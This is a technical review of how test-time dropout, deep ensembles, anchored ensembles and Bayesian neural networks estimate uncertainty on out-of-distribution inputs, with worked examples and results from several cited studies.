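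*Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information from Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2019) compares a network trained without dropout to one trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. The data are sensor readings from a large water-cooled chiller in normal operation and with six kinds of fault, each at four levels of severity. Both networks were trained only on normal operation and the most severe faults, then tested on milder ones. The dropout network's outputs were averaged over 100 random dropout masks, which usually gives nearly the same prediction as switching dropout off. Both networks misclassified the mildest form of all six faults, often with high confidence, so dropout at this rate did not flatten the average prediction. But the mildest faults often look much like normal operation, so they are hardly far from the training data.

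Tests on inputs similar to the training data are more common than tests on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With dropout off for prediction, accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.3% at every rate, which gives almost no reason to prefer one training rate over another. With dropout on, accuracy fell to 96.2% at the highest rate. Neither result shows how the networks behave on OOD inputs.

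### Why random masks resemble a Bayesian average

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argue that anyone who trains with dropout is already doing approximate Bayesian inference. An exact Bayesian method would average predictions over the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data. For a large network this is too expensive to compute. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution Q and adjusts Q to minimise

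−average over Q of log p(data | w) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a measure of how far Q is from the prior. Minimising this sum brings Q as close to the true posterior as its simple form allows.

Gal and Ghahramani choose a Q that sets randomly chosen columns of a weight matrix to zero, which has the same effect as dropping units. The first term is then the training loss averaged over random masks, and dropout training estimates it with one mask per example at each step. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on the squared weights. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore fits Q, and test-time dropout draws samples from it.

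The Bayesian model behind this argument is a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such random function into the next. Gal and Ghahramani derive the equivalence for networks of any depth, if dropout precedes every layer of weights. Many image classifiers don't meet this condition because they use dropout only before the last layer.

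For regression, their predicted variance at an input is

variance of the outputs across masks + 2Nλ/(q l²)

Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of weight decay, q is the probability of keeping a unit and l is a constant that sets the width of the prior. The second part represents noise in the data and is the same for every input, so stronger weight decay increases it equally for familiar and unfamiliar inputs if the other constants stay fixed. Only the variance across masks can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

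The derivation doesn't establish how good the approximation is. Training is a search for the best Q of this form, but even the best one may be far from the posterior.

### Osband's objection

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole training set leaves the distribution of a dropout network's outputs unchanged. Training minimises the average loss per example, which stays the same when every example appears twice. A Bayesian posterior would become narrower, because the copies would count as additional evidence. They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, but it exposes a real weakness in dropout, whose rate does not depend on the data. Osband had criticised test-time dropout on similar grounds in 2016.

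Suppose a model has one input, which is always 1, and the target is also always 1. With a keep probability of 0.5 and squared error, training minimises (1 − w)² + w², where the second term is the variance that dropout adds. The best weight is 0.5, so the model outputs 0 when dropout removes the input and 1 when dropout keeps the input and doubles it. The standard deviation across masks is 0.5 whether the model trains on ten examples or ten million. If the targets had noise of variance 1, the Bayesian posterior for the weight under a very wide prior would have a standard deviation of 0.32 after ten examples and 0.0003 after ten million.

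With 100 copies of the input, each with its own weight and its own chance of being dropped, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1. So it depends on the number of units and the dropout rate, but not on the amount of data.

The lemma assumes that the weight penalty stays fixed as data accumulate, but with a fixed Gaussian prior it should shrink. Even with a shrinking penalty, the one-input model's spread grows with more data. Adding a penalty of w² to its loss gives a standard deviation of 0.33, which rises to 0.5 as the penalty shrinks toward zero.

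One of Gal and Ghahramani's own experiments shows a similar effect. They trained a simulated agent that collected rewards in a two-dimensional world and chose each action by running the network with a single random dropout mask. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by making occasional random moves. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to the random moves it was still making, whereas the other agent had stopped exploring by then.

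Osband's objection concerns how much data the network has seen. Predictions can still vary more between dropout masks on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, because dropout's training penalty reduces this variance only at the training inputs. In the classifier whose second input was always zero in training, the weight on that input stays at 0.8 without weight decay. At (0, 5), a single prediction without dropout has a confidence of 0.98. With test-time dropout on the inputs and a keep probability of 0.5, half the masks drop the second input and give a confidence of 0.5, while the others give almost 1, so the average is 0.75.

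Weight decay removes this disagreement, because the second input has no effect under any mask once the unused weight has shrunk to zero. Gal and Ghahramani's argument requires weight decay to represent the prior, so the two regularisers have opposing effects in this example.

### Learned dropout rates

Some evidence suggests that the dropout rate matters less than Osband's argument implies. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks of TanH units, which level off for large inputs, with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The higher rate gave a larger spread early in training, but by the end the two spreads were almost indistinguishable. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that both had approached the spread of the underlying Gaussian process.

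Yu and colleagues found that the spread depended more clearly on the dropout rate. On familiar inputs, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 more than tripled the average spread of predictions across masks for handwritten digits. It increased the spread by 60% for predicting clicks on advertisements and by 10% for predicting film ratings as numbers. The rate can therefore change the spread a great deal, though it doesn't determine it in every network.

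Another reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. Concrete dropout (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) adjusts a separate rate for each layer during training, so the spread of the predictions can respond to the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation as data accumulate, but note that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how far it is from exact inference.

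A learned dropout rate is also the same for every input. If the weights stay the same, lowering a layer's rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the spread in its weighted sums to about a tenth of its original size, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Learning the rate can therefore make the network more certain as data accumulate without making unfamiliar inputs stand out.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues tested both fixed and learned dropout rates in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agent moved through a grid of 12 by 4 squares with a wall across the middle. In training it always started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half, earning 100 points for arriving and losing one for each other step. A second environment swapped the two sides, which put the agent in states it had never seen. Throughout 10,000 episodes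 of training, they measured the network's uncertainty about the agent's chosen actions in both environments.

Neither kind of dropout reliably gave higher uncertainty in the mirrored environment than in the familiar one. Uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirrored environment, especially early in training, but the order later reversed. In the familiar environment, uncertainty did not fall consistently, and at times it rose. Networks with several output layers trained on different random subsets of the data, a variant of the ensemble that needs less computation, were more uncertain in the mirrored environment throughout training.

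The rise may occur because the network predicts higher values for familiar states as the agent learns to reach the target. The units that produce those values would then make larger contributions, so dropping one would change the output more. The fixed-rate network also dropped only 5% of its units, and Sedlmeier and colleagues used just 10 masks for each estimate. They say they cannot tell whether the failure is general or specific to their environments.

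### Far from the data, disagreement decides

For classification, what test-time dropout does far from the data can be worked out exactly in a small case. Suppose that the gap between two logits is the sum of contributions from 100 units, each of size c, and that the keep probability is 0.5. Dropout turns each contribution into either zero or twice its value, so its mean is c in size and its standard deviation is c. The units are dropped independently, so their variances add up to 100c², and the standard deviation of the sum is 10c whatever the signs of the contributions. The mean depends on how many contributions favour each class:

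| Units for and against the predicted class | Mean of the gap | Mean divided by standard deviation | Averaged confidence far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100c | 10 | 1.00 |
| 60 and 40 | 20c | 2 | 0.98 |
| 55 and 45 | 10c | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Scaling up the input eventually multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same and the averaged confidence approaches a limit, as in the proofs about Bayesian averages. With 55 units against 45, the averaged confidence is 0.70 when c is 0.1 and 0.84 when c is 1, and it hardly changes as c grows further. With dropout off, the confidence in this case would tend to 1.

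The limit also depends on the dropout rate. With a keep probability of 0.9, the standard deviation relative to c is only a third as large. A split of 55 to 45 then has a ratio of 3, and the averaged confidence tends to about 0.999, so the same network would look almost certain at this rate but fairly uncertain at the earlier one.

Training pushes the units towards agreement on familiar inputs, because the variance penalty for a given total is smallest when all contributions are equal and have the same sign. Scaling up a familiar input preserves this agreement, so test-time dropout remains confident however far the input is from the training data. An unfamiliar pattern may break the agreement. If the 100 signs were random, the averaged confidence far from the training data would be 0.75 on average, below 1 but well above the flat prediction of 0.5.

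This conflicts with an explanation in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025), which interprets dropout as an approximation to the bootstrap, a method that refits a model to resampled versions of the data. According to the paper, unfamiliar inputs rely on a broader set of parameters and are therefore more sensitive to dropout. But if the units' contributions are equal in size and sign, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 2 for four units and 10 for a hundred, so a broader set makes the prediction less sensitive. The paper also acknowledges that dropping units at prediction time does not fully reproduce training on different subsets of the data, and that higher dropout rates increase the uncertainty, which was Osband's complaint.

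Dropout in earlier layers, which the 100-unit case leaves out, can change which later units are active. This may create more disagreement than the table shows, but again only if the masks lead to different answers.

### Wider bands in regression

In regression, the spread of the predictions matters in itself, not only relative to the mean. The standard deviation, 10c, grows with distance even when all 100 units push the output in the same direction. The band around a ReLU network's predictions therefore widens as the input is scaled up, whereas a classifier with the same units would become more certain. So test-time dropout can look much better in regression plots than in classification.

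Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and used them to predict far beyond the data. With dropout off, a ReLU network with five hidden layers predicted zero at a distant point, which was the average concentration because they had centred the data. This prediction came with no measure of uncertainty. With dropout on at prediction time, the average prediction was just as poor, but the uncertainty band around it was wide and grew with distance. For a TanH network the band stayed bounded, and they enlarged it to make it visible in the plot.

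Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NNVA*, found a similar pattern using an artificial curve, sin(2πx) − x. They trained a small network on values of x from −2 to −1.5 and from −1 to 0.5. The band from test-time dropout was wider in the gap between these ranges and kept widening beyond 0.5. The scaling argument can explain the widening beyond the data but not the wider band in the gap, where different dropout masks must have produced different curves.

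Both demonstrations have a single input variable, so inputs can leave the training range only along a direction the network already uses. An uncertainty band that widens in the right places may also be too narrow to contain the true values.

### Blends of two digits

Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, tested classification along a familiar direction. They trained several models to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, then took one image of each digit and formed the blends

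t × (image of a 1) + (1 − t) × (image of a 0)

for t between −1 and 2. At t = 0 the blend is the 0, at t = 1 it is the 1, and in between it mixes them. Outside this range, the formula exaggerates the difference between the digits. At t = 2, for example, it doubles the brightness of the 1 and subtracts the 0. They repeated this for 100 pairs and measured the average entropy of the predictions.

All the models were uncertain about an even mixture of the two digits. Beyond the two digits, a Gaussian process became uncertain, but test-time dropout and two Bayesian neural networks did not. One of these networks used mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian distribution. The other used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples all the weights together and usually represents the posterior more accurately. Dropout's crude approximation of the posterior is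 therefore unlikely to be the main reason it failed here.

The confidence would be explained by logits that change linearly with t. If the gap between the logits is −6 for the 0 and +6 for the 1, it is zero halfway between the two digits and 18 at t = 2. Any mask or weight sample that separates the digits is likely to give a positive gap at t = 2, so averaging makes little difference.

The Gaussian process behaves differently because its kernel measures similarity to the training examples. Liu and colleagues prove that if an input has little similarity to any of them, the probability of each of the two classes approaches 0.5, much as in a radial basis function network. But their Gaussian process took as input 20 features from a separate network, which they had trained with dropout, rather than the pixels themselves. If that network had given a blend the same features as an ordinary digit,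 the Gaussian process would have been equally confident about both. The theorem doesn't guarantee low uncertainty on familiar inputs.

The blends are a demanding test, and a model may not need to be uncertain about all of them, since an image slightly beyond t = 1 is still almost an ordinary 1. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in two dimensions, with one cluster of training points for each class. The Gaussian process was uncertain far from both clusters, while test-time dropout and the Bayesian networks were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. Changing the dropout rate, adding up to four hidden layers or using up to 10,000 units did not alter this pattern.

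### Unfamiliar digits, rotated digits and chiller faults

With dropout on at test time, the network did become less certain when Liu and colleagues gave it digits it had never seen. The average entropy was 0.02 to 0.04 for ones and zeros and 0.33 to 0.50 for the digits from 2 to 9. The maximum for two classes is 0.69. An entropy of 0.33 corresponds to a confidence of 0.90 and one of 0.50 to a confidence of 0.80, so the predictions for unseen digits were still not close to an even split. They did not report the figures with dropout off, which might have been similar.

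Gal and Ghahramani showed how disagreement can arise on such inputs by gradually rotating an image of a 1 and running each version through the network with 100 dropout masks. As the image turned, the predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images in the middle, the logits for different digits overlapped across masks, and a digit's probability could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. This matches the case in which the units disagree, although the experiment rotated only one image.

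In the chiller experiment, disagreement between dropout masks also helped identify mild faults. Jin and colleagues listed each network's plausible diagnoses for the two mildest levels of the six faults, 12 cases in all. For the network without dropout, they listed every state with a probability above 20%, and the true fault appeared in 2 cases. For the dropout network, they added states whose probability varied strongly across masks, and the true fault appeared in all 12. The dropout network's lists were longer, averaging 2.7 of the seven possible states compared with 1.2, but length alone would not explain why they always included the true fault.

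They could not choose the dropout rate by ordinary validation, because the validation data contained no unfamiliar faults. They raised the rate until predictions on familiar states began to deteriorate, and settled on 0.1. This procedure keeps the network accurate on familiar inputs, but it does not test whether the network's uncertainty on other inputs is adequate.

### Unfamiliar photographs

Liu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer, then tested it on photographs from CIFAR-100. Test-time dropout with 20 masks worked better than switching dropout off, but the network still made confident predictions for many of the photographs, some with a probability above 0.9. Part of this confidence may be reasonable, because CIFAR-100 includes foxes and bears, which resemble the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10.

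Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, removed such related classes and measured detection directly. Ray trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers, 50 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 and random noise. The dropout network dropped half the features before the last layer and used 20 masks:

| | No dropout | Test-time dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
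| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 classes | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
| AUROC, noise | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.893 |
| Average AUROC | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.883 |

Using dropout at prediction time improved the score by about 0.01 on the two collections of real photographs and worsened it by about the same amount on noise. The results for each network without an ensemble come from a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

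The comparison doesn't isolate dropout either, because the dropout network was six percentage points more accurate, and more accurate networks tend to have fewer low-confidence mistakes on familiar images. If the gap between correctly and incorrectly classified images were the same as Krumpl and colleagues found on ImageNet, six points of accuracy would raise the AUROC by about 0.014, twice the average gain in the table, even if nothing changed on the unfamiliar images.

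The scores also differ. Ray used one minus the softmax confidence for the network without dropout, and mutual information for test-time dropout. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0.69 if half the masks give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, but zero if every mask gives each a probability of 0.5. An image therefore counts as familiar by this measure if every mask gives a completely flat prediction, as an ignorance prior would require.

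## Comparisons with Bayesian networks and ensembles

Test-time dropout produces disagreement by masking a single set of weights. A Bayesian network instead averages over all the sets of weights that are plausible given the data, and an ensemble averages over a few networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Weight decay can remove some of the disagreement that makes these averages useful.

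### One set of weights or an average over many

Training with weight decay finds the single most probable set of weights under a Gaussian prior. Scalia and colleagues contrast this with the Bayesian prediction, which weighs every set of weights w by its probability given the data:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

Suppose that only two sets of weights are plausible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that both fit the training data. On an input far from that data, the first set gives class A a probability of 0.99 and the second gives class B a probability of 0.99. Training with weight decay selects the first set because it is more probable, so the network predicts A with a confidence of 0.99. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of both sets, weighted by their probabilities, and gives A a probability of about 0.60.

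The prior behaves similarly. When Wenzel and colleagues tested untrained networks, only the average of the networks' predictions was close to uniform. Suppose each network gives one randomly chosen class out of ten a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each. Every network then has a confidence of 0.91, but the average over many networks gives every class a probability of about 0.1. The uncertainty appears only in the average, so a method that keeps one network can lose it.

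Wenzel and colleagues also compared the Bayesian average with a single network trained with the same prior and training loss, using training sets of different sizes. When they trained an image classifier on fewer CIFAR-10 photographs, the test loss rose sharply for the single network but only gradually for the Bayesian average. For a classifier of film reviews, the loss rose faster for the Bayesian average. With large training sets, the single network had the lower loss. They suspect that the Gaussian prior is part of the cause.

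*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disagrees, finding no strong evidence that Gaussian priors are particularly bad and that their details affect performance relatively little. It also concludes that ensembles approximate the Bayesian prediction more closely than several widely accepted Bayesian approximations do. But even if the prior matters little on familiar test inputs, it may matter a great deal where there are no training data to outweigh it.

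### An ensemble in the two-coordinate example

The classifier whose second input was always zero in training shows what weight decay does to an ensemble. Let each member start with its own random value of the unused weight w₂, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.8. At (0, 5), the gap between a member's two logits is 5w₂, so these gaps have a standard deviation of 4. Without weight decay, training never changes w₂, and the disagreement remains. With the earlier learning rate of 0.1 and decay of 0.0005, it nearly vanishes after 100,000 steps:

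| At (0, 5), for a large ensemble | No decay | After 100,000 steps with decay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the logit gap | 4 | 0.03 |
| Average confidence of one member | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Probability of class A, averaged over members | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The averaged prediction is flat without decay because the members make confident predictions that contradict one another, and flat with decay because each member's prediction is nearly flat. Decay therefore helps someone who can use only one network. In an ensemble, it leaves the averaged prediction unchanged but removes the disagreement between members, so a detector based on mutual information would classify (0, 5) as similar to the training data.

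The loss is more serious in regression. Suppose the members predict a quantity instead of a class, and their second weights start at the same values as before. Without decay, their predictions at (0, 5) have a standard deviation of 4, which warns the user that the data don't determine the prediction there. After 100,000 steps with decay, the members all predict nearly zero and agree to within about 0.03, and in regression zero is a definite answer.

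Early stopping preserves the disagreement because it leaves w₂ at its starting value. It can also make the ensemble less confident than longer training would. At (1, 5), the familiar input favours class A and the unfamiliar one has an arbitrary effect. Without decay, w₁ reaches 5.83 after about 3,500 steps and 9.2 after 100,000, and the averaged confidence at (1, 5) rises from about 0.91 to 0.98. Weight decay also holds w₁ at 5.83, so both methods give a confidence of 0.997 on the training example at (1, 0). But weight decay removes the disagreement over w₂, so its averaged confidence is also 0.997 at (1, 5), compared with about 0.91 for early stopping.

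Small ensembles estimate the average only roughly. With five members and no weight decay, the averaged probability of class A at (0, 5) would typically be between 0.3 and 0.7.

Decay removes disagreement more completely in this example than it would in a deep network. The example's penalised loss has only one minimum, so all members eventually reach the same weights. A deep network's loss has many minima, and members that reach different ones can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Decay removes only the disagreement that comes from weights the training data don't affect.

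### Pulling each network towards its own random draw

Anchored ensembles keep this disagreement by changing the point towards which the weights shrink. Each member m draws its own anchor aᵐ from the prior and trains with the penalty

(λ/2) ‖w − aᵐ‖²

In an unused direction, each member's weight moves to its anchor rather than to zero. If the anchors have a standard deviation of 0.8, the outputs at (0, 5) keep a standard deviation of 4 however long training lasts. Early stopping corresponds to the same penalty with the starting weights as anchors, so it also preserved the members' disagreement.

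Randomised prior functions, which Osband and colleagues proposed in the paper that criticises test-time dropout, achieve this without changing the penalty. Each member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one:

output(x) = trainable network(x) + fixed random network(x)

On the training data, the trainable network learns to compensate for the fixed one, so their sum fits the targets. The data don't constrain the sum in an unused direction, so weight decay can shrink the trainable network's response there to zero. The fixed network's response remains, and it differs between ensemble members.

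For linear regression, one can check how closely anchoring reproduces the Bayesian answer. Take n examples whose input is always 1, with noise of variance 1 and a prior of variance 1 on the weight. The Bayesian standard deviation of the weight is 1/√(n + 1), which is 0.30 for ten examples. An anchored member ends at

w = (y₁ + … + yₙ + a)/(n + 1)

The anchors alone give a standard deviation of 1/(n + 1), or 0.09, which is too small. If each member also adds its own random noise of variance 1 to the training targets, the standard deviation becomes exactly 1/√(n + 1). This exact match depends on the model being linear and the noise being Gaussian. With no relevant data, n is zero and both versions give the prior's standard deviation of 1.

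The size of the disagreement in an unused direction therefore comes entirely from the prior, and the training data cannot show which prior is right. In the two-coordinate example, a decay of 0.0005 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 32. Anchors drawn with that standard deviation would give the outputs at (0, 5) a standard deviation of 160, compared with 4 for anchors drawn with a standard deviation of 0.8.

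Anchoring also doesn't make a network uncertain about every distant input. In a ReLU network without biases, the output at (5, 0) is exactly five times the output at (1, 0). Any difference between ensemble members is also multiplied by five, so members that agree on the training example (1, 0) also agree at (5, 0), whatever their anchors or fixed random networks.

### Ensembles outside the training range

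*Deeply Uncertain* (Caldeira and Nord, 2020) compared ensembles with two alternatives by training networks to estimate the gravitational acceleration g from simulated measurements of a pendulum: its mass, length, swing angle and ten noisy timings of its period. The formula is g = 4π²L/T², where L is the length and T the period. The training data covered values of g from 5 to 15 m/s² and lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres.

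The three methods were an ensemble of ten networks, a Bayesian network trained by variational inference, and test-time dropout with learned dropout rates. All the networks had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units.

Caldeira and Nord first lengthened the pendulum while keeping g in its training range. They measured how far the predicted error bars departed from the actual errors, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. The error bars included an estimate of the measurement noise. Averaged over six runs, the results were:

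| Length of the pendulum | Ensemble | Variational Bayesian network | Learned dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 m (as in training) | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 m | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 m | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.21 |

Learned dropout had the best error bars on familiar pendulum lengths and the worst on unfamiliar ones, so choosing a method by its results on familiar data would have been a mistake. Its learned dropout rates had fallen below 0.0001 in every layer, so hardly any units were dropped and the passes almost always agreed. The ensemble's members disagreed more outside the training range, but the disagreement grew slowly, and the ensemble's error bars were still too narrow for the longest pendulums.

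All three methods did much worse when g rose above 15. The networks predicted values near the top of the training range and never higher, and the error bars severely understated the errors. The inputs need not be large for this to happen. For example, a half-metre pendulum at g = 25 has a period of 0.89 seconds. That length and period are each within their training ranges, and only their combination is new. The proofs about scaled-up inputs do not cover this case. The members of the ensemble also made similar mistakes, so their disagreement gave little warning.

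Caldeira and Nord nevertheless recommend ensembles, and note that earlier comparisons reached the same conclusion. One was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by Ovadia, Snoek and colleagues, an influential early test of predictive uncertainty on shifted data. In another, Scalia and colleagues found that ensembles consistently gave better uncertainty estimates than test-time dropout when predicting molecular properties.

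Ensembles can be only slightly better than single networks at detecting unfamiliar images. In Ray's comparison on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's average AUROC was 0.883, only 0.016 higher than a single network's, and the ensemble's higher accuracy on familiar images could explain the whole difference.

Two methods that need only one network scored higher than the ensemble. A nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of training images, reached 0.897. ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before measuring confidence, reached 0.887.

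Ray trained these networks with a weight decay of 0.0005 and early stopping, and scored the ensemble by the variance of its members' class probabilities. This score is zero when all members give the same flat prediction, as they do in the two-coordinate example after long decay. To find out whether decay weakened the ensemble's signal here, one could score the same ensemble by the entropy of its averaged prediction and retrain it without decay.

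### Tuning weight decay for one network or for the ensemble

Practitioners usually choose the weight decay that works best for one network, then train every member of the ensemble with it. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the ensemble prefers a different value. They trained image, graph, table and text classifiers with a range of decay strengths and chose the best strength by validation loss, once for a single network and once for the whole ensemble. They also report ensembles trained without decay. The error rates and losses on test data were:

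| Data and number of members | Decay tuned for one network | Decay tuned for the ensemble | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 | 4.1%, 0.129 | 4.1%, 0.127 | 6.6%, 0.247 |
| NCI1 graphs, 4 | 19.2%, 0.443 | 18.5%, 0.435 | 18.1%, 0.741 |
| Forest cover types, 8 | 3.3%, 0.084 | 3.2%, 0.083 | 3.1%, 0.082 |
| News articles, 8 | 7.6%, 0.232 | 7.6%, 0.232 | 7.8%, 0.328 |

Weaker decay worked better for the ensemble on three of the four tasks. On CIFAR-10, for example, the best value fell from 0.00075 to 0.00056. The gains were small, and removing decay raised the loss substantially on every task except forest cover.

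A formula explains why an ensemble might want weaker decay:

loss of the ensemble = average loss of its members − ambiguity

The ambiguity is the average loss of the ensemble's members minus the ensemble's loss. It is never negative, and it measures how much the members' disagreement helps. Tuning a single network doesn't take it into account. On CIFAR-10, the ambiguity is 0.03 with the decay tuned for one network and 0.20 without decay. On the other tasks, removing decay multiplied it by about 2.5 to 9.

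This fits the idea that decay suppresses disagreement, but larger logits could also contribute. Networks without decay tend to have larger logits, and doubling all the logits increases the average member's loss from existing disagreements. The larger ambiguity may therefore reflect overconfidence as well as more varied predictions.

The weaker decay that Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend would not preserve the disagreement in unused directions. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes through the data with a momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the total effect of each gradient by about ten. With either of the two tuned values, a weight that receives no gradient from the data would shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. Performance on validation images from the same source would give no reason to keep such a weight.

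They also compared two ways of stopping early, using networks trained without weight decay. One stopped each member when its own validation loss stopped improving. The other trained all members until the loss of their averaged prediction stopped improving. The second method trained the networks for longer and gave lower error and loss on every task, even though the individual members usually became more overconfident.

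With the longer training, disagreement fell for forest cover, rose for news articles and hardly changed for the other two. All these tests used familiar inputs, so it remains unknown which tuning method gives the better warning on OOD inputs.

### Priors over functions that do not express ignorance

Even exact Bayesian averaging would not necessarily make a network uncertain far from its training data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once data from a small region have ruled out h, the model is certain of g everywhere, even where it has seen no data. A Bayesian model is uncertain on out-of-distribution inputs only if its prior allows functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.

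To see which functions neural networks allow, D'Angelo and Henning use the fact that an infinitely wide network with suitable random weights is a Gaussian process, for which Bayesian averages can be computed exactly in regression. The variance of the function at a new input x is

variance(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

Here k is the kernel, which measures how strongly the values at two inputs are related, the xᵢ are the training inputs, and the βᵢ are coefficients that depend on the data. The model starts with the prior variance k(x, x), and the training data reduce it by the sum.

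A radial basis function (RBF) kernel has the same prior variance everywhere, and its k(x, xᵢ) fades with distance. The data therefore reduce the variance only near the training inputs, which is how an ignorance prior should behave. The kernel of a ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance grows with the length of the input, and the relation between two inputs depends on the angle between them. For one hidden layer without biases, the correlation at an angle θ is

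(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

This is 1 for two inputs in the same direction, 0.32 at a right angle and 0 in opposite directions. Applying both kernels to noise-free training points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives the following standard deviations, in units of the prior standard deviation at a distance of 1 from the origin:

| Input | RBF kernel with length scale 1 | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a training point | 0 | 0 |
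| (5, 0), further along the familiar direction | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), in the unused direction | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| (0, 5), further along the unused direction | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Even with exact averaging over infinitely many units, the ReLU model is completely certain at (5, 0). It is uncertain in the unused direction, where a single network trained for a long time with weight decay would output zero. Bayesian averaging therefore restores the uncertainty that weight decay removes in unused directions, but it does not supply the uncertainty missing along familiar ones. In classification, the corresponding result is Kristiadi and colleagues' limit, which keeps the averaged confidence below 1 but does not bring it down to one half.

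D'Angelo and Henning also tested finite networks, sampling their weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of training points. Networks of moderate width already had patterns of uncertainty like those of the infinite ones. Networks with cosine units behaved much like the RBF kernel, so the choice of unit can make a network uncertain far from its training data when a Gaussian prior on the weights alone does not.

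The scale of the weight prior also affects uncertainty away from the data. In a one-dimensional regression, two Gaussian priors on the same network both gave good fits but very different uncertainty there. The first prior used the same variance for every weight regardless of the network's width, and the second divided that variance by the number of units. For a layer of 100 units, random functions vary ten times as much under the first prior as under the second. Ordinary weight decay with one coefficient for all weights corresponds to the first prior, so widening a network changes its implied prior over functions even if λ stays the same.

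They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU model on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 examples per pair. Its uncertainty was much higher for one familiar test digit than for one image of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They chose the digit with the highest uncertainty and the clothing image with the lowest, so the example proves that the two groups overlap but not that the model fails on average.

Their last objection is that high uncertainty far from the data can be wrong. They generated data from a periodic curve and compared an RBF kernel with one that assumes periodicity. The periodic model had about half the test error, 0.014 against 0.029, though with wide margins of error, and the data were roughly 60 times as probable under it. Its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the training range. That is justified if the curve really is periodic, but if it isn't, the training data may not reveal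 the mistake. A method that selects priors by how well they explain the training data can therefore select the one that gives less uncertainty far from the data.

One could instead choose the weight prior so that the network approximates an RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning point out that available methods enforce this only on a chosen set of inputs. For a network with 3,000 hidden units, functions drawn from the prior matched the intended ones inside that set but not outside it. The programmer must therefore know in advance where unfamiliar inputs will lie, much as when training on out-of-distribution examples.

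### Computing costs and guarantees

The methods differ in cost and in what anyone can prove about them:

| Method | Training | Each prediction | What is provable away from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with weight decay | one run | one pass | In linear networks, the response to unused directions vanishes with enough training |
| Test-time dropout | one run | often 20 to 100 passes | No general guarantee of uncertainty |
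| Ensemble of M networks | M runs | M passes | No general guarantee of disagreement |
| Anchored ensemble of M networks | M runs | M passes | In linear regression with noisy targets, the members are exact Bayesian samples |
| Gaussian process with an RBF kernel | grows with the cube of the number of examples, if exact | grows with the number of examples | Uncertainty returns to its prior level |

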